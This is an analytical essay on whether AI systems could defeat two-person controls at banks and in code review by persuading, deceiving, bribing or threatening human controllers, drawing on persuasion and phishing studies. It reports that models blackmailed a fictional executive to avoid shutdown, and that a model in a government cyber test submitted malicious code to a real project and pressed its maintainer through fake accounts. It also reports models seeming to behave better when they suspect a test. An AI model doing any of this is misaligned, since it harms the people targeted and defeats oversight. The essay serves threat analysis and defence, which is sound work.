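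Researchers have tested parts of this scenario, but apparently not the whole. AI probably helps the adversary much more with finding and persuading people than with paying them or keeping them quiet.

| What the adversary needs | What AI makes easier | What stays hard |
|---|---|---|
| Find the controllers | Searching the public profiles of a whole workforce | Learning who will be on duty |
| Fit the message | Writing a different message to each person | Learning about private debts and fears |
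| Be believed | Fluent conversation under several false names | Making a stranger's offer seem genuine |
| Pay | Very little | Getting a clerk to trust the promise |
| Confirm that each person did their part | Checking digital acts, such as signatures | Checking physical acts, such as unlocking a door |
| Finish before anyone reports | Acting within minutes | Getting past a compulsory delay |

### Finding people and fitting the message

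*Spear phishing* means sending someone a deceptive message tailored to them. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) describes an AI tool that gathered public information about a target, wrote and sent a personal email, and assessed whether the deception had worked. Researchers tested it in an experiment with 101 volunteers. An adversary with such a tool can contact many more people than one who researches each target by hand.

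An attacker also needs to know whom to contact. The criminals who approached the BBC's Joe Tidy wrongly assumed that he had high-level access to its systems. An AI system could avoid this problem by writing to everybody, but any recipient could then report it.

Experiments have produced different results on how much personal information makes an AI system more persuasive. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites one in which GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, beat human debaters when it had demographic information about the other person. It also cites large studies in which tailored messages worked little better than strong general ones. A 2025 study of 76,977 people, 19 models and 707 political issues found that a model's later training and its instructions affected persuasion far more than its size did, according to *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026). *Evaluating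 Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) notes that the same research found only small effects from personalisation, while another team found that messages fitted to people's psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive. It suggests that the results may differ partly because the teams defined personalisation differently.

The evidence on personalised messages is also thin. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study that explicitly tested them. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) reports that AI-written appeals for donations beat human-written ones across levels of personalisation, so an AI message may not need much tailoring to work.

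These experiments mostly used facts such as age or personality, which help in choosing an argument. A recruiter would rather know about a gambling debt or a sick child, because that helps in deciding how much to offer. In the earlier example of a clerk whose minimum price was either $30,000 or $80,000, half of the profitable thefts never took place because the other clerk had to guess the price. A recruiter who knew it would lose none of those thefts.

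### How persuasive are AI models?

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best comparison with skilled people. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with an AI model or a human who tried to persuade them, and then rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with an AI model about a neutral topic. The human persuaders included debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The researchers paid them to prepare and offered prizes of up to £1,000.

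| Human persuaders | Number | Change in agreement, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coached debaters had practised against the AI that beat them and had seen what it would have said in their place. None of the 275 people tested was clearly more persuasive than the average AI. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar gap on immigration, where the AI models' average effect was about one and a half times that of the study's human condition.

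The AI's advantage over the debaters came largely from speed. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters.

This matters for recruitment because an AI system that poses as a person would have to write at a believable speed. At that speed, it would be about as persuasive as a coached elite debater, but it could hold thousands of conversations at once. For this kind of attack, the number of conversations may matter more than the extra persuasiveness gained by writing faster.

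### From changing an opinion to committing a crime

A clerk who is persuaded that banks are greedy may still refuse to release a fraudulent payment. Researchers have begun to measure AI's effect on people's actions as well as their opinions. In their final study, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real money for a children's charity.

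Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, used real petitions to test AI persuasion on 14,779 British adults. To sign, people had to go to another website and enter their name and email address. Conversations with AI, averaging about seven minutes, raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with a control group.

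The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Giving people facts changed their opinions but had no special effect on whether they signed. An AI model's scores in opinion experiments may therefore be a poor predictor of its ability to get people to act.

Effects on signing were also concentrated among people who already supported the petition. If bribery works the same way, AI would be better at persuading clerks who are already half willing than at corrupting honest ones. Suppose 5% of clerks are half willing, the rest never accept, and a skilled AI recruiter doubles the half-willing clerks' chance of accepting from 40% to 80%. The acceptance rate across all clerks rises from 2% to 4%, and the chance that two randomly chosen clerks both accept rises from 0.04% to 0.16%. A two-person control magnifies any gain in persuasion, because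 doubling each person's chance quadruples the chance for the pair. But even if the recruiter persuaded every half-willing clerk, both clerks would accept in only one pair in 400.

Akbulut and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, studied manipulation more directly in nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. They gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal, such as steering someone towards one side of a financial or health decision. Participants then had to decide whether to back their views with money. The model changed beliefs and behaviour, but the results varied by country and topic, and using manipulative tactics more often did not consistently make it more successful.

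Signing a petition is legal and takes a minute, and Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues say that their results may not extend to higher-stakes behaviour. Their participants were also paid to keep talking, whereas a clerk can stop replying. These experiments show that AI can get people to take small steps they can justify to themselves, and a patient recruiter might lead someone through a series of such steps, but the experiments did not measure how many people would agree to commit a crime.

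### Would a clerk believe the offer?

*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) used public social media data to write deceptive emails with AI and asked people to rate them. Participants found the AI-written emails less suspicious than known phishing emails. Of the 10 AI-written emails rated most suspicious, 7 had weak personalisation, compared with 2 of the 10 rated least suspicious.

The most suspicious emails were mainly false security warnings, romantic lures and offers of something in return for a favour, which would include a bribe. A routine request that seems to come from a colleague is easier to believe, which suggests that AI will help adversaries more with deception than with bribery. Deception also avoids most of the obstacles to recruitment, because a clerk who thinks a payment is genuine feels no guilt, fears no punishment and has nothing to report. The thieves at Bybit and Drift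 relied on this kind of deception.

Cheap AI could make real bribe offers harder to believe. If every clerk receives fluent offers each month from swindlers who never pay, a fluent offer is no longer a sign of a serious buyer. If nine offers in ten are worthless, a promise of $1 million is worth at most $100,000 to a clerk who can't tell which offers are real. The adversary would have to prove it was serious by paying a deposit, which AI does not make cheaper.

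Using one AI system to write every message also links the clerks' decisions, much as having the same person bribe both clerks does. If the system's messages are good enough to convince one clerk, they are more likely to convince the other.

### Payment, proof and threats

An AI broker has the same trouble as a human one getting paid accomplices to trust it. It can set up automatic payments, but only for acts that a program can verify. An AI system acting for itself might have even more trouble winning their trust, because nobody could sue it, arrest it or know whether it would still be running when the payment was due.

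An AI system would not need money to threaten controllers. In simulations that the American AI company Anthropic published in June 2025, models from several developers threatened to reveal a fictional executive's affair to stop him from shutting them down. The tests showed that models can produce blackmail, but because the executive was fictional, they did not show that anyone would give in to it.

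Blackmail works only on someone who would rather commit the crime than have their secret exposed. If the adversary needs two particular clerks, both must have such a secret, and both must believe that obeying once will end the matter. Threats of violence can work on almost anyone, but they have to be credible. The Northern Bank gang made its threats credible by putting armed men in two homes. An AI system would have to hire people to do that, and any of them could go to the police. It could also bluff, but a clerk who can call home and confirm that everyone is safe has less reason to obey.

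### Several false personas and one reviewer

Software projects use a two-person control called *code review*. One person proposes a change to a program, and another, often called a maintainer, must approve it before it takes effect. In open-source projects, which anyone can read and contribute to, the two may never have met. An adversary who proposes the change needs to win over only the maintainer.

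An AI model tried this in July 2026, during a cybersecurity test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the model submitted malicious code to a real project and used several fake accounts to press the maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused.

False accounts matter because a reviewer may count them as separate opinions. Suppose a maintainer thinks there is a 20% chance that a change is safe, and that an honest stranger would endorse a safe change with probability 0.8 and an unsafe one with probability 0.2. Each endorsement multiplies the odds by four, so three of them raise the maintainer's confidence from 20% to 94%. But if one adversary controls all three accounts, they would endorse the change whether or not it was safe, so the maintainer's confidence should stay at 20%.

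The adversary in this example exploits the independence assumption by inventing people whose agreement looks independent, without corrupting a second controller. The same trick could work on a bank clerk who gets an email from a supplier, a call from the supplier's lawyer and a reminder from head office, all produced by one AI system. A human gang can do this too, but it needs people to play the parts and keep their stories consistent. Jeff Foley of the security company Veracode told Cyber Daily that the model's actions resembled campaigns that developers already face, but were faster, more persistent and larger in scale.

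False personas are most dangerous when they can become controllers themselves. If a project lets any two trusted accounts approve a change, an adversary that earns trust for two of its own accounts over time has defeated the rule without recruiting anyone. A bank avoids this by meeting its clerks in person and checking their identities.

### Would an AI system do this unprompted?

In AISI's test, Anthropic's Mythos 5 had to find protected data on a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given it internet access and switched off its cyber safeguards. Nobody told the model to deceive anyone, but it turned to outsiders as a way to find the data. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs.

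AISI researchers then put eight models through 100 simulated scenarios to check whether the behaviour was a fluke (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*). Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%. The other six did so in at most 8% of runs, and two of them never did.

Later Anthropic models scored 1% or below, but they were also much more likely to suspect they were being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not tell whether these models were better behaved or just better at recognising a test. The result for GPT-6 Astra is also uncertain, because in 89% of its runs it stated in its reasoning that the simulation had made up the results it was seeing, so it might act differently in a real network.

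Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the original incident with added information suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Mythos 5 kept attacking, even in versions where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person. An AI system's answers about what it would do may therefore be a poor guide to how it treats people who are in the way of its goal.

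These results concern attacks on software, and none of the models tried to recruit a pair of controllers. The results do make it more plausible that an AI would act as an adversary on its own behalf, mainly by showing that a model can decide to deceive people simply because they are in the way of an ordinary task.

### How mass approaches link the warnings

An AI system that approaches many people creates many possible witnesses. In the earlier pitch-risk example, each person reports the approach with probability 0.3. If the system approaches 20 clerks in one morning, the chance that at least two report it is more than 99%. If the reporting probability is only 0.1, the chance is still 61%.

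Two similar reports are much more convincing than one. If the bank that receives five false reports a year, from honest mistakes and invented accusations, gets them on random days, two will fall on the same day only about once in 29 years. A manager who gets two reports of strange offers in one morning can reasonably freeze large payments immediately, whereas a single report might only justify a closer look.

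Tailoring each message also helps the adversary avoid detection. If one clerk reports a job offer, another a threat and a third an odd request from head office, the security team may not see that the reports are connected, especially if it records only the type of message. Comparing what each sender wanted, and when, would reveal more than comparing the wording.

A report at one organisation can also warn others. Suppose 100 banks each require two particular clerks to approve a large payment, and an AI system tries to recruit both clerks at every bank. With the same rates, it has a 1% chance of recruiting both at any one bank and a 51% chance of causing at least one report there.

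| How the adversary approaches the 100 banks | Chance of recruiting both clerks somewhere |
|---|---|
| One bank at a time, and banks keep reports to themselves | 63% |
| One bank at a time, and the first report stops the campaign everywhere | 2% |
| Ten banks, before the first report stops the campaign | 10% |
| All 100 banks, before any report takes effect | 63% |

The last row is the strongest reason to fear simultaneous approaches. Contacting everyone at once lets the adversary try every pair of clerks before the first warning spreads, although it does not make any pair easier to recruit. A human gang could hardly approach 200 clerks in one day. The adversary still needs its two recruits to act that same day, so a one-day delay on large payments would give roughly 50 banks time to warn the others.

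A delay is useful only if someone notices the problem. In the July test, the model's unsanctioned actions began on 25 July. AISI's monitoring had not been built to watch the model as it worked, and AISI did not detect the actions until 28 July. It then stopped every run within an hour.

### The strongest arguments on each side

The best argument that the attack could work is that the adversary loses little by failing. A human broker who makes a bad pitch may go to prison, which limits how many pitches anyone will make. An anonymous AI system can fail thousands of times and learn from each refusal. It has no accomplices who might confess, and it can keep talking to a hesitant clerk all night. Like a human broker, it also spares each clerk the risk of raising the subject with the other. If even a few organisations pair two half-willing people and impose no delay, a search on this scale may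 find them.

However, AI doesn't reduce the penalty for the people it recruits. Both clerks still appear in the bank's log, and each still depends on the other to keep quiet. A strict two-person rule is particularly resistant because the adversary can't replace a named controller who silently refuses. A written pitch, unlike a whispered one, also gives an honest clerk a copy to show the security office. That makes reporting easier, although AI also makes such messages easier to fake.

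There is a similar disagreement in writing on AI-assisted seizures of power. On one view, the need for human helpers is a safeguard, because a coup needs soldiers, officials and technicians, and some of them will refuse or reveal the plot. If each helper has a 10% chance of exposing the plot, a plot with 20 helpers has an 88% chance of exposure. With three helpers, the chance falls to 27%.

AI could reduce the number of helpers an adversary has to persuade by doing their work instead. This could happen with two-person controls too. If a bank replaces both payment clerks with copies of one AI model, a message that misleads one copy will probably mislead the other. The adversary would no longer have to tailor an offer to a second person and win them over, which would otherwise be the hardest task.
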